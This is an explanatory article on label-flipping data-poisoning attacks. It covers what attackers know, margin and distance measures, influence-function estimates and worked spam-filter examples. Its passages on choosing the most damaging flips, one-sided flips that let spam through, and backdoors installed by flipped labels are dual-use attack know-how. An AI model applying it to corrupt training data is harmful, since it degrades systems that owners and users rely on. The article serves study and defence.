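# Label-flipping attacks: training points near the decision boundary and the attacker's knowledge of the model

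## What a label-flipping attack is and who could carry one out

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes some of the labels in a machine-learning classifier's training set from right to wrong, so that training produces a worse classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Its owner trains it on examples that people have already assigned to classes, using an algorithm that adjusts the program until it reproduces those assignments as closely as it can. The assigned classes are the labels, and the examples and labels together are the training set. The attacker leaves the emails, images or records themselves unchanged. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which also includes inserting new examples and altering the content of existing ones.

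### The decision boundary and the margin of a point

Suppose a simple spam filter uses only two measured quantities, called features: the number of links in an email and the number of exclamation marks. Each email is then a point on a graph, with links on the horizontal axis and exclamation marks on the vertical axis. The training set holds three legitimate emails, at (2, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and three spam emails, at (4, 4), (7, 5) and (6, 8). Training produces a straight line between the two groups, where links plus exclamation marks equal six, and the filter classifies everything beyond that line as spam. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. With thousands of features, the boundary is a surface that nobody can draw, but it still separates the classes.

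The filter also gives each email a score, (links + exclamation marks − 6) / 2, which is positive on the spam side of the boundary and negative on the other. An email's margin is its score if it is labeled spam, and its score with the sign reversed if it is labeled legitimate. The spam email at (7, 5) has a margin of 3, and the one at (4, 4) has a margin of 1. A legitimate newsletter with five links and three exclamation marks has a score of 1, so its margin is −1 and the filter misclassifies it as spam. An email with a margin near zero is one the filter could easily have classified the other way.

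### Support vector machines, briefly

Much of the early experimental work on label flipping used the support vector machine (SVM). Many lines would separate the six emails, and training an SVM finds the one with the widest empty strip between the classes. In the example, that strip runs from (2, 2) to (4, 4), with the boundary down its middle. The emails at those two points, called the support vectors, determine the line by themselves, so training without the other four would produce the same line.

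Real data seldom separates so cleanly. SVMs therefore usually have a soft margin (the word here means the strip, not the margin of a single point), which tolerates some points inside the strip or on the wrong side, at a price. As Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, set it out, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

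where w holds the weights on the features, yᵢ is the label of example i (+1 or −1) and f(xᵢ) its score, so that yᵢ f(xᵢ) is its margin. The first term is small when the strip is wide. The second, the hinge loss, charges nothing for a point with a margin of 1 or more and steadily more as the margin drops below 1. C sets the exchange rate between the two. A large C makes training bend the line to accommodate stray points, and a small C lets it put up with them. C is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the owner fixes before training. With a soft margin, the points inside the strip or on the wrong side also become support vectors.

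No straight line will do if, say, the spam forms a ring around the legitimate mail. A kernel gets round this. It is a function k that measures how similar two inputs are, and the SVM scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, with each weight αᵢ between 0 and C

The resulting boundary can curve in the original space. In the formula, C also caps the weight that any one training example can have in the score, whether or not it is corrupted, and this limit matters for an attack.

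### Flips, budgets and aims

A label flip replaces the correct label of a training example with a wrong one and leaves its features unchanged. With more than two classes, the attacker can choose among several wrong labels, although the basic version in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) picks one at random. The flip budget is the largest number or share of training labels that the attacker may change. Xiao and colleagues assume that every flip uses the same amount of this budget. This keeps the mathematics manageable but is generous, because a reviewer is more likely to notice blatant spam marked "legitimate" than a borderline newsletter marked "spam".

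A budget given as one percentage also hides how many labels the attacker can choose from. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) splits the budget into the share of examples whose labels the attacker can reach and the share of those that the attacker may flip. Someone who can reach half the training set and flips a tenth of those labels has the same 5% budget as someone who can reach 5% and flips all of them. When El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied the two shares separately, on a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, wide reach was often more damaging than a higher flipping rate for the same total. They explain this by the greater number of candidates, which gives the attacker more chances of finding harmful flips. Their attacker was unusually strong, able to read the model's parameters and choose new flips in every round of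 training. The advantage of wide reach probably carries over to someone who alters a stored dataset once, but the size of the damage may not.

An untargeted attack, the main subject here, aims to raise the test error, which is the share of new, correctly labelled inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these as "availability" attacks because a classifier that makes errors on all kinds of input becomes unusable. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction on a few chosen inputs, such as mail from one sender, without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack trains the model to predict the attacker's chosen class whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over an image, and to behave normally otherwise.

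Label flips alone can install a backdoor, so the results of backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with those of untargeted attacks. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced one such backdoor attack, FLIP, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack flips 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels, or 3%. The network trained on them assigned 99.7% of the triggered images to the attacker's class and lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. That result is close to ideal for a backdoor attacker but poor for an untargeted attacker, who wants to reduce overall accuracy.

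### Who can alter labels

Few owners of large classifiers label all their own data. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain that practitioners need more and more training data, so they automate and outsource its curation, which exposes them to attack. Crowd workers supply many of the labels, and Dey and Islam add that a shared "teacher" model supplies some. In both cases, a third party controls the labels but not the images.

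El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi list several ways an attacker could gain control of labels. An attacker might compromise the annotation software and rewrite labels in the database without touching the raw data. An employee at a data provider might have access only to the label fields. Someone might control a fraction of the crowd workers. An outside labelling firm is in the strongest position because it may handle every label in the set. If it were dishonest or compromised, it would have the wide access to labels that made the difference in their experiment.

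A system's users can also carry out the attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that if a spam filter retrains on its users' reports, an attacker needs only an account protected by that filter. They also mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked users to confirm its verdicts. Researchers have also trained detectors on data from websites that hire workers for spam campaigns, and the administrators of those sites can pollute the data.

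The best first-hand account of a real label-flipping attack is *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written by someone who worked on anti-abuse at Google. It describes advanced spammer groups that reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. It gives no figure for how much these reports changed the filter, if they changed it at all. The spammers also had a narrower aim than an untargeted attacker. They changed labels only from spam to "not spam", to get their own mail through, and had no obvious interest in the filter's other mistakes.

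There seems to be no well-documented recent public case of a deliberate, untargeted label-flipping attack on a working classifier, although the owner of an attacked classifier might have little reason to announce it. The closest news reports from 2026 describe careless work by paid contractors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that several contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models had lost the work for handing it to an AI. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, in International Business Times, says that another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told 404 Media of choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This is the account of one anonymous person, who stated no plan to harm a model and had some doubt that the choices made any difference,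 but it shows that a paid labeller can submit wrong labels on purpose and keep getting work. Goldblum and colleagues nonetheless cite a survey in which organisations feared poisoning in general significantly more than other attacks on machine learning.

### What the attacker may know

Being able to change labels is one thing, and knowing which ones to change is another. For a spam filter, an attacker may or may not know:

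- the training data, meaning the emails and their correct labels, whether all of them, only the part within reach, or a similar collection from elsewhere;
- the features that the owner computes from each email;
- the model type, for example a linear SVM, an SVM with a kernel, or a neural network of a certain design;
- the hyperparameters, such as C and the settings of the kernel;
- the training procedure, which includes how the owner cleans and shuffles the data, how long training runs, the random starting point where there is one, and how often the filter retrains.

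A white-box attacker knows all five. There are usually no parameters to steal, because the victim model, the classifier the owner trains on the altered labels, does not exist yet when the attacker picks the flips. But a white-box attacker knows enough to train the clean model, the one the unaltered labels would have produced, and then try out flips on private copies. Xiao and colleagues assume an attacker with this knowledge. NIST defends the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case, but concedes that it is very strong.

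A black-box attacker knows none of the five, apart from any examples that come with the labels they can reach. They may still have query access, meaning they can send emails to the current filter and see what it does with them. Grey-box covers everything in between. NIST's examples include knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters, and knowing the features while holding data drawn from the same source as the training set. A grey-box attacker often trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim model and chooses flips that damage the surrogate, hoping they will also damage the victim. The term "grey-box" is so broad that it means little unless the writer specifies which items the attacker knows.

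An attacker's route to the labels is only a rough guide to what they know. A labelling firm may hold the entire training set but not know what kind of model the client will train on it. A spammer with a few accounts sees little of the data but can keep watching which messages get through. An insider on the owner's team could know everything about both the data and the model.

### The claim about boundary points

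An attacker who flips labels at random needs no knowledge of the model, so NIST describes label flipping as a simple black-box strategy. NIST also warns that the method may require corrupting a large percentage of the examples to make a classifier unusable, so an attacker who can flip only a few labels will want to choose which ones.

In the best-known direct test, on SVMs in 2012, flipping the labels of the points nearest the decision boundary was the least damaging choice, although it is commonly claimed to do the most damage. The reasoning behind the claim is that the classifier is least sure of these points. In an SVM, the boundary also depends on the support vectors, which in the six-email case are exactly the nearest points, so changing their labels seems certain to move it. Nearest-first selection also takes little compute. The attacker trains one clean model or a surrogate, sorts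 the examples by closeness to its boundary, and flips labels from the top of the list until reaching the limit on flips. Furthest-first selection starts from the other end of the list, and random selection gives the baseline that any other rule should beat. Searching for the set of flips that does the most harm together takes much more computation.

So somebody judging how exposed a classifier is needs to do more than count the borderline examples and guard those. They need to know who can change its training labels and how large a share those people could reach. They also need to know which of the five items those people know, and which they could reconstruct well enough with a surrogate. Another question is whether closeness to the boundary, on a measure the attacker can compute, predicts damage for this type of model trained in this way. If the owner checks the labels before training,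 the assessor also needs to know whether the flips that the check catches are the ones that would have done the harm.

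## How to measure a training point's distance from the boundary

To rank training examples by distance from the boundary, an attacker needs their features, something that defines a boundary, and a single scale for comparing them. The boundary can come from the clean model or a surrogate, though some measures use only a rule for how similar two examples are. The attacker also needs the current labels, because they can't tell from distance alone which side of the boundary an example belongs on. Different reasonable scales can rank the same examples quite differently.

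### Distance in a support vector machine

For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest distance from an input x to the boundary is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the six-email spam filter both weights are ½, so ‖w‖ is about 0.71, and the spam email at (4, 4), with a score of 1, lies 1.41 from the line. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every email, dividing by it never changes their order. It matters only when someone compares distances across two classifiers. The formula also drops the sign. The misclassified newsletter, with a margin of −1, lies exactly as far from the line as the spam at (4, 4), with a margin of 1.

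An SVM with a kernel draws a flat boundary too, but in a different space, which usually has many more dimensions and which the kernel never writes out. The distance there is still |f(x)| / ‖w‖, with

‖w‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

Researchers call this the feature space, and call the space of the original measurements (links and exclamation marks) the input space. A point's distance from the boundary can differ between the two. With the popular Gaussian kernel, similarity falls toward zero as two inputs move apart, so the other training emails add almost nothing to the score of an email unlike any of them. Training usually has to raise that email's own weight until its margin reaches 1 or the weight reaches C. The email then ranks beside the points on the edge of the strip, even if the nearest email of the other class is far away in the input space.

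### Score gaps, entropy and gradients in a neural network

A neural network with several classes computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. As Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define it, the boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their scores tie. The simplest measure of closeness is therefore the gap between the two highest scores:

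gap(x) = f₁(x) − f₂(x)

where f₁ is the highest score and f₂ the runner-up's. Taking the score of the labelled class minus the best of the others gives a version with a sign, which is negative when the network disagrees with the label.

Entropy uses all the classes. The network turns its scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), and the entropy is

H(x) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely.

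Neither number is a distance. Elsayed and colleagues note that the exact distance in input space is intractable for deep networks, and they approximate it by treating the scores as if they changed in a straight line from x:

d(x) ≈ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

The gradient ∇f describes how fast the score changes with the input, so the formula divides the gap by that rate. For a linear classifier, it gives the SVM distance exactly. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports a test of this estimate on networks with 938 to 6.4 million parameters, in which 200 test points were followed along the gradient to find where the score reached zero. The estimate was typically accurate, and more so in the larger networks. But all 200 points lay where two classifiers gave opposite answers, so most were probably close to the boundary, where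 a straight-line estimate works best.

For points further away, a method called DeepFool repeats the calculation, moving the input to the estimated boundary and recomputing the gradients there until the prediction changes. The estimated distance is the length of the total displacement from the original input. It may be longer than the true distance, because a shorter route may exist, but it can't be shorter.

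Suppose a filter sorts mail into personal, newsletter and spam, and gives three emails these invented scores and gradients:

| Email | Scores (personal, newsletter, spam) | Probabilities | Gap | Entropy | Gap ÷ gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8, 0.0 | 0.54, 0.44, 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1.0 |
| B | 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.22 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.6 |
| C | 4.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 3.0 ÷ 10 = 0.3 |

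The gap ranks A closest to the boundary, because the filter's scores for personal and newsletter are nearly equal. Entropy ranks B closest, because all three classes are still plausible. The estimated distance ranks C closest, because the scores change so steeply around it that a small alteration would close even a wide gap. An attacker who could flip only one label and chose the nearest point would therefore pick a different email under each measure. With only two classes, the gap and the entropy always give the same order, because the gap determines both probabilities.

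The literature calls nearly all of these quantities "margins". *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes differences in class scores from distances in input space and distances in a hidden layer, one of the network's intermediate representations of the input. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), the distance also has a sign, which is negative for a training point on the wrong side of the boundary. Readers therefore need to know which margin a writer computed before they can interpret a claim that "low-margin" points are dangerous.

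*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the score gap, which is quick to compute, can replace input-space distance, which takes much more computation. In a network's last layer the boundaries are flat, and the distance to one of them is the score gap divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. The gap alone ranks points in the same order only if those vectors are all equally far apart. The paper compared the gap with an estimate of input-space distance on 10,000 test images, using networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. The correlation reached 0.86, but was weaker for two of the networks. The comparison may not mean much for ordinary networks, because small changes can alter their predictions on practically every image.

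Input-space distance may not be the right measure for label flips. It measures how much an image would have to change to alter the prediction, but a label-flipping attacker does not change images. A flipped label affects the model through training, which responds to the scores and the network's internal representation. This favours the score gap or a feature-space distance, which also take less computation.

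### Measures that need no trained classifier

An attacker with features and labels but no model can look at each example's neighbours. Dey and Islam use this score for example i:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[yⱼ ≠ yᵢ], summed over the k nearest neighbours j

The bracket counts 1 when the neighbour's label differs and 0 when it agrees, so d(i) is the share of neighbours that disagree. A value near one half suggests that the point lies where two classes mix. With k = 20 the score can take only 21 values, so points can tie. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, 396 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images tied at the maximum of 1, and their order in the dataset decided which came first.

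The silhouette value compares an example with whole classes:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the average distance from example i to the other examples with its label, and b(i) is the average distance from example i to the members of the nearest other class. The result ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the example is well inside its own class, a value near 0 means it lies between two classes, and a negative value means another class is closer on average. *Defending the Defender* (Sheikh, Singh and colleagues, 2023) lists silhouette clustering among the methods attackers have used to choose which labels to flip.

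Among the six emails, the legitimate email at (2, 2) and the spam email at (4, 4) are equally far from the boundary, but their silhouette values are 0.60 and 0.07. The spam email's value is lower because the spam emails are more spread out, and (4, 4) is nearly as far from its own class as from the other. Nearest-first selection by silhouette would therefore put the spam email first, while the SVM distance ties the two.

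Both measures also depend on how the attacker computes the distance between two examples, so the attacker must choose a space even without training a classifier. For example, counting links in tens would change which emails are neighbours. Raw pixels are a poor measure of how alike two images are, so Dey and Islam compare representations from a neural network.

### Points the model has already seen

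A large neural network can memorise its training set, including examples it would misclassify if it had not trained on them. Memorisation gives those examples high scores, so they all look far from the boundary. Held-out scoring avoids this by scoring each example only with models that did not train on it. For example, one can split the data into five parts, train five models, each on a different four parts, and score each part with the model that did not train on it. This takes five training runs instead of one.

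The effect appears even in the six-email filter. If the owner leaves the spam at (4, 4) out of training, the boundary moves to the line where 5 × links + 3 × exclamation marks = 33. The new filter narrowly misclassifies that email as legitimate, with a margin of −0.06, compared with 1 under the original filter. Leaving out (2, 2) instead cuts that email's margin from 1 to 0.2.

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did something similar on a large scale to find out which images a network had trained on. They trained 128 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, so many networks had trained on each image and many had not. For one picture of a ship, the networks were at least 99.98% confident in the right class whether or not they had trained on it. Confidence shifted much more for outliers, including a bird labelled as a cat. If that pattern holds generally, memorisation hides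 typical examples less than the odd and ambiguous ones that a ranking by closeness is meant to find.

However, a memorised point is far from the boundary only when distance is measured by its score. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track input-space distances during training on three image datasets. After a jump in the first pass through the data, the average distance shrank, with no significant difference between training and test images. A network can therefore grow more confident about an image while the boundary moves closer to it. To a first approximation, this happens if the slope of the score gap with respect to the input grows proportionally faster than the gap itself. Held-out scoring corrects the gap and the entropy. These averages give less reason to think that it changes input-space distance,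 though they could conceal changes for individual images.

Neighbour measures have the same problem if their features come from a network trained on the labels in question. Dey and Islam used the disagreement score to look for flipped images in CIFAR-10 after the FLIP backdoor attack. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a random flipped image scores higher than a random unflipped one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the altered labels, but 0.995 when the same type of network was trained on the correct labels, so the low value came from fitting the wrong labels rather than from training on labels in general. Features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without these labels, gave 0.967.

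### Labels that were wrong before the attack

Real training sets contain accidental labeling errors, and these tend to lie near the decision boundary, the same region that a ranking by distance singles out. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) divides such errors into those that are uniform, those that depend on the class, and those that depend on the example's features. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) describes a common model of the last type, in which the chance of a wrong label falls steadily with distance from the boundary. This pattern is assumed, but it is a natural assumption because people also hesitate over borderline cases.

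An already mislabelled example may have a small distance, a strongly negative margin, a negative silhouette value or 20 out of 20 neighbours with a different label. A list sorted from the lowest margin upwards therefore starts with the examples that fit their labels worst, not with the borderline ones. If there are only two classes, flipping a wrong label corrects it, so the attacker uses up flips repairing the data. Skipping every example with a negative margin avoids most of this, but it also discards correctly labelled hard cases such as the newsletter. Ignoring the sign does not help, because Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were on average significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, so they also tend to appear near the top of an unsigned list.

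### Choosing the new label when there are several classes

The runner-up class is the least conspicuous wrong label because a reviewer could make the same mistake. The least likely class produces the largest error signal. The attack in *BadLabel* (2023) picks the new label that maximises the training loss. With the usual loss, −ln p, that is the class with the lowest probability. For email C above, the loss would be 3.1 if the attacker relabelled it as a newsletter and 4.1 as spam. An attacker can choose a wrong label at random without a model.

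Random label flips are a weak attack because they spread the wrong labels across many classes. Suppose an attacker flips 45% of the labels in each of ten classes. If the new labels are random, each wrong class receives about 5% of the examples, and the right label outnumbers each wrong label by about eleven to one. If all the flips from a class go to the same wrong class, the ratio is 55 to 45. Among similar examples, the right label stays the most common until the attacker has flipped 90% of them at random, or half of them to a single wrong class.

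*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that the most harmful new label depends on the individual example, so tests that apply one fixed rule to every example are too optimistic. It also argues that wrong labels do the most harm where the true class is much more likely than the next most likely class. Email C fits that description, with odds of nearly 20 to 1, but an attacker who uses the score gap to pick the points nearest the boundary would choose email A.

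Tramèr and colleagues directly compared ways of choosing the wrong label, but they measured loss of privacy, not test error. They added four mislabelled copies of an image to the training set, left the original alone, and measured how easily an outsider could then tell whether the network had trained on the original. Giving all four copies the same random wrong label worked slightly better than using either the runner-up or the least likely class. Giving each copy a different wrong label worked much worse, so consistency mattered more than the choice of class.

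Experiments that measure test error often fix the rule for choosing the wrong labels in advance. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added examples equal to 3% of the training set, with each label y replaced by 10 − y. This lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, by 0.16 percentage points. Read literally, the rule leaves class 5 with its correct label. It also ignores which classes the network finds similar, so we can't tell from the small loss how much larger it would have been with better-chosen labels.

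## What flipping one label does to a classifier

Two arguments favor flipping the labels of points near the decision boundary first. An SVM depends on its support vectors, which include the points closest to the boundary. Predictions near the boundary are also the easiest to change, because a small shift in the boundary is enough. Flips elsewhere therefore seem to be wasted on examples that training ignores.

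*Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* treats the SVM's reliance on a subset of its training examples as a security risk when an attacker can manipulate labels. In a preliminary study, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM's learning. But an SVM can be vulnerable to label flips even if the labels of its support vectors are not the best ones to flip.

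### The support-vector argument on six emails

The six-email spam filter is small enough to retrain by hand. With C = 1, training gives the same boundary as before, where links plus exclamation marks equal six. The spam email at (6, 8) is furthest from the boundary, with a margin of 4. Xiao and colleagues call such a point a reserve vector, because it has zero weight in the SVM's score, and deleting it leaves the boundary unchanged.

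If an attacker relabels it as legitimate, its margin drops from 4 to −4 and its hinge loss rises from 0 to 5. Retraining then moves the boundary to 8 × links − 5 × exclamation marks = 19.5. The boundary has turned 77 degrees, and extra exclamation marks now make an email look more legitimate. The new filter gets two of the six emails wrong: the one with the flipped label and the spam at (4, 4), which still has its correct label.

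Flipping the label of either support vector has less effect. If the attacker relabels the spam at (4, 4), the boundary moves to 3 × links + exclamation marks = 21, a turn of 27 degrees. If the attacker relabels the legitimate email at (2, 2), it moves to 2 × links + exclamation marks = 4, a turn of 18 degrees. In both cases the filter misclassifies only the email with the flipped label.

The last step of the argument is therefore wrong. A distant example has no effect on training because it has the right label and a comfortable margin, and flipping the label removes both. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that a reserve vector with a flipped label is likely to become a support vector of the new SVM, which pulls the boundary towards it. Six emails are enough to refute the argument, but they don't show which points do the most damage in a typical dataset.

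### Removing an example and flipping its label

The same distinction holds for logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, s(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). For an example with features x, label y (+1 or −1) and margin m, the training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient with respect to the parameters, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises, is

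−s(−m) · y · x

Here x includes a constant 1, so the intercept counts as one more weight. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, ignoring any penalty on large weights. Changing the data makes this sum nonzero, and retraining moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the new sum.

Removing the example takes its gradient out of the total, which changes the total by s(−m)·y·x. Flipping its label also removes that gradient, but puts the gradient for the wrong label, s(m)·y·x, in its place. The total change is

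s(−m) · y · x + s(m) · y · x = y · x

because s(−m) and s(m) always add up to 1. The margin has dropped out. At a margin of 0.1 the weight on y·x is 0.475 for a removal, and at a margin of 4 it is only 0.018, about 26 times smaller. For a flip it is 1 at both margins. The confidently classified example contributed almost nothing while its label was right, but the wrong label contributes 0.982.

The appendix to *DIVINE* (2021), a paper on a method for finding influential training points, reaches the same result, although some signs in its printed derivation are wrong. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack on logistic regression also does not use the margin. Their attacker ranks examples by the inner product of x with the direction in which the correct labels would move the parameters. Flipping examples whose inner product is large and has the right sign does the most to reverse that movement.

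The boundary claim has more support under the hinge loss. The gradient of this loss is −y·x when the margin m is below 1 and zero when m is above 1. Flipping the label changes the margin to −m, so the wrong label contributes y·x whenever m is above −1. Flipping an example with a margin between −1 and 1 therefore changes the gradient by 2y·x, half from losing the right label and half from gaining the wrong one. The table gives the weight on y·x in each case.

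| Margin | Logistic, removal | Logistic, flip | Hinge, removal | Hinge, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a support vector on the edge of the strip, with a margin of exactly 1, the effect of a flip falls between those for near and distant points. In an SVM, flipping a point near the boundary therefore gives an initial push up to twice as large as flipping a distant one. This is an advantage, but a much smaller one than for removing points, where the initial push is 1 for a near point and 0 for a distant one.

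The intuition about boundary points may well come from studies of removing training points. Standard influence scores measure what happens when an example gets slightly more or less weight in training, and an appendix to *DIVINE* reports that on its synthetic data these scores correlate strongly with distance to the boundary. The appendix also considers how much the average training loss must rise before the model predicts the opposite class for a given example. Where the classes overlap, the rise is small, because a model with similar parameters can fit the opposite label. Training can therefore fit a wrong label there without changing the rest of the boundary much.

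The push also lasts longer for a distant point. In logistic regression, a flipped label at a margin of 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.525, which shrinks as soon as the boundary moves to accommodate it. One at a margin of 4 starts at 0.982 and still has a weight of 0.5 when the boundary reaches it. With the hinge loss, the push stops once the point is on the wrong label's side of the boundary by a margin of 1, which takes a change in score of 1.1 for the near point and 5 for the distant one.

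### Shifts, tilts and flips that cancel

Two flips with equal weights can still have different effects, because x differs. For a linear classifier with a straight boundary, each example can be described by two numbers: d, its distance from the boundary, positive on the spam side, and t, its position along the boundary. If the score is d, the weight on d is 1, and the weight on t and the intercept are both zero. In logistic regression, flipping an example changes the gradient by y × (d, t, 1), with one entry for each parameter.

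The table shows the sum of the changes for each pair of flips. "Near" means 0.1 from the boundary and "far" means 4. The two emails in each pair are either both at position t = 2 along the boundary or at opposite ends, the first at t = 2 and the second at t = −2.

| Pair of flipped emails | Push on weight of d | Push on weight of t | Push on intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: one spam, one legitimate, same position | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
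| Near: both spam, opposite ends | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Near: one spam, one legitimate, opposite ends | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Far: one spam, one legitimate, same position | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Far: both spam, opposite ends | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Far: one spam, one legitimate, opposite ends | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The push on the weight of d, which acts at right angles to the boundary, is the sum of the flipped points' margins, so it is small for near points. The pushes on the intercept and on the weight of t have opposite signs for the two classes, so they cancel when the flipped emails come equally from both sides and lie in similar places. Nearest-first selection ignores both class and position along the boundary. If the two classes are about equally common near the boundary and equally spread out along it, most of these pushes cancel, as in the first row. The hinge loss doubles every near push, but that still gives only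 0.4 against 8 for the weight of d and leaves the other two pushes at zero.

A push along the normal lowers the weight of d, which makes the classifier less confident everywhere but doesn't by itself move the boundary, because the score still changes sign at d = 0. The classifier reverses all its predictions only if the weight falls below zero. However, a lower weight makes the boundary easier to move, so distant flips increase any shift or tilt. The angle of the tilt depends on the weight of t divided by the weight of d. A weight of 0.2 on t turns the boundary by 11 degrees when the weight of d is 1, and by 45 degrees when the weight of d has fallen to 0.2. An intercept of −0.2 shifts the boundary by 0.2 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

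Flipping points near the boundary can have a larger effect if the attacker chooses them by class and position as well as by distance. Flipping only spam emails pushes the intercept in one direction, so the boundary shifts into the spam region and the filter lets more spam through. The spammers who reported spam to Gmail as "not spam" were making one-sided flips like these. With the hinge loss, one-sided flips near the boundary initially push the intercept twice as hard as distant ones. Flipping spam at one end of the boundary and legitimate mail at the other tilts the boundary, and Xiao and colleagues coordinate flips across the classes to do this.

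The one-sided strategy is also limited because the shifted boundary misclassifies the spam it has passed over but correctly classifies any legitimate mail that used to lie on the wrong side. If the classes overlap there, these corrections offset much of the harm until the boundary has moved well into the spam region.

### Estimating a flip without retraining

Retraining the model once for every possible flip is impractical with thousands of examples, so researchers often use an influence function, which estimates the result from the clean model alone. As *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) explains, the method rests on a second-order Taylor expansion around the original optimum. It treats the training loss as a bowl with the slope and curvature that it has at the clean model's parameters. For one flip in logistic regression, the estimate is

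θ_new ≈ θ − (1/n) · H⁻¹ · y · x

where θ holds the clean model's parameters and n is the number of training examples. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Where the curvature is low, the same push moves the parameters further. For several flips, the attacker adds up the y·x terms before multiplying by H⁻¹.

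To estimate how much this changes the loss on one test input, the attacker takes the inner product of the parameter change and the gradient of that input's loss. This gives a useful ranking of flips for a targeted attack. An untargeted attacker who does the same with the average loss over many test inputs meets a difficulty. If the test data resemble the training data and the model has no strong penalty on large weights, training has already brought the average gradient close to zero. The estimated effect is then close to zero for every flip, and the damage comes from the curvature:

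extra average loss ≈ (1/2n²) · vᵀ · H⁻¹ · v, where v is the sum of y·x over the flipped examples

If ten flips each push by the same amount in the same direction, v is ten times as long as for one flip and the extra loss is a hundred times as large. If their pushes cancel, v and the extra loss are both close to zero. The effect of a flip depends on the other flips in the set, which no ranking of single examples can account for. The formula measures loss, which can rise because the classifier is less confident in correct predictions as well as because it makes more wrong ones, so a large value doesn't guarantee a large rise in test error.

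The approximation becomes less reliable as the number of flips grows, because the parameters leave the region where H was fairly accurate. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, tested it by looking for the smallest set of training examples that would reverse one test prediction if relabelled. They used logistic regression on loan data and four text datasets. Their algorithm estimates how much relabelling each example would change the predicted probability, sorts the examples by that estimate, and adds up the effects until they cross the classification threshold. When they relabelled the chosen examples and retrained, the prediction changed in 51% to 87% of the cases in which the algorithm had found a set, depending on the dataset and the features.

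Yang and colleagues also compared relabelling with removal on clean training data. The table gives the average size of the sets their algorithms returned, with the removal figures taken from the better of two algorithms.

| Dataset | Training examples | Labels to flip | Examples to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

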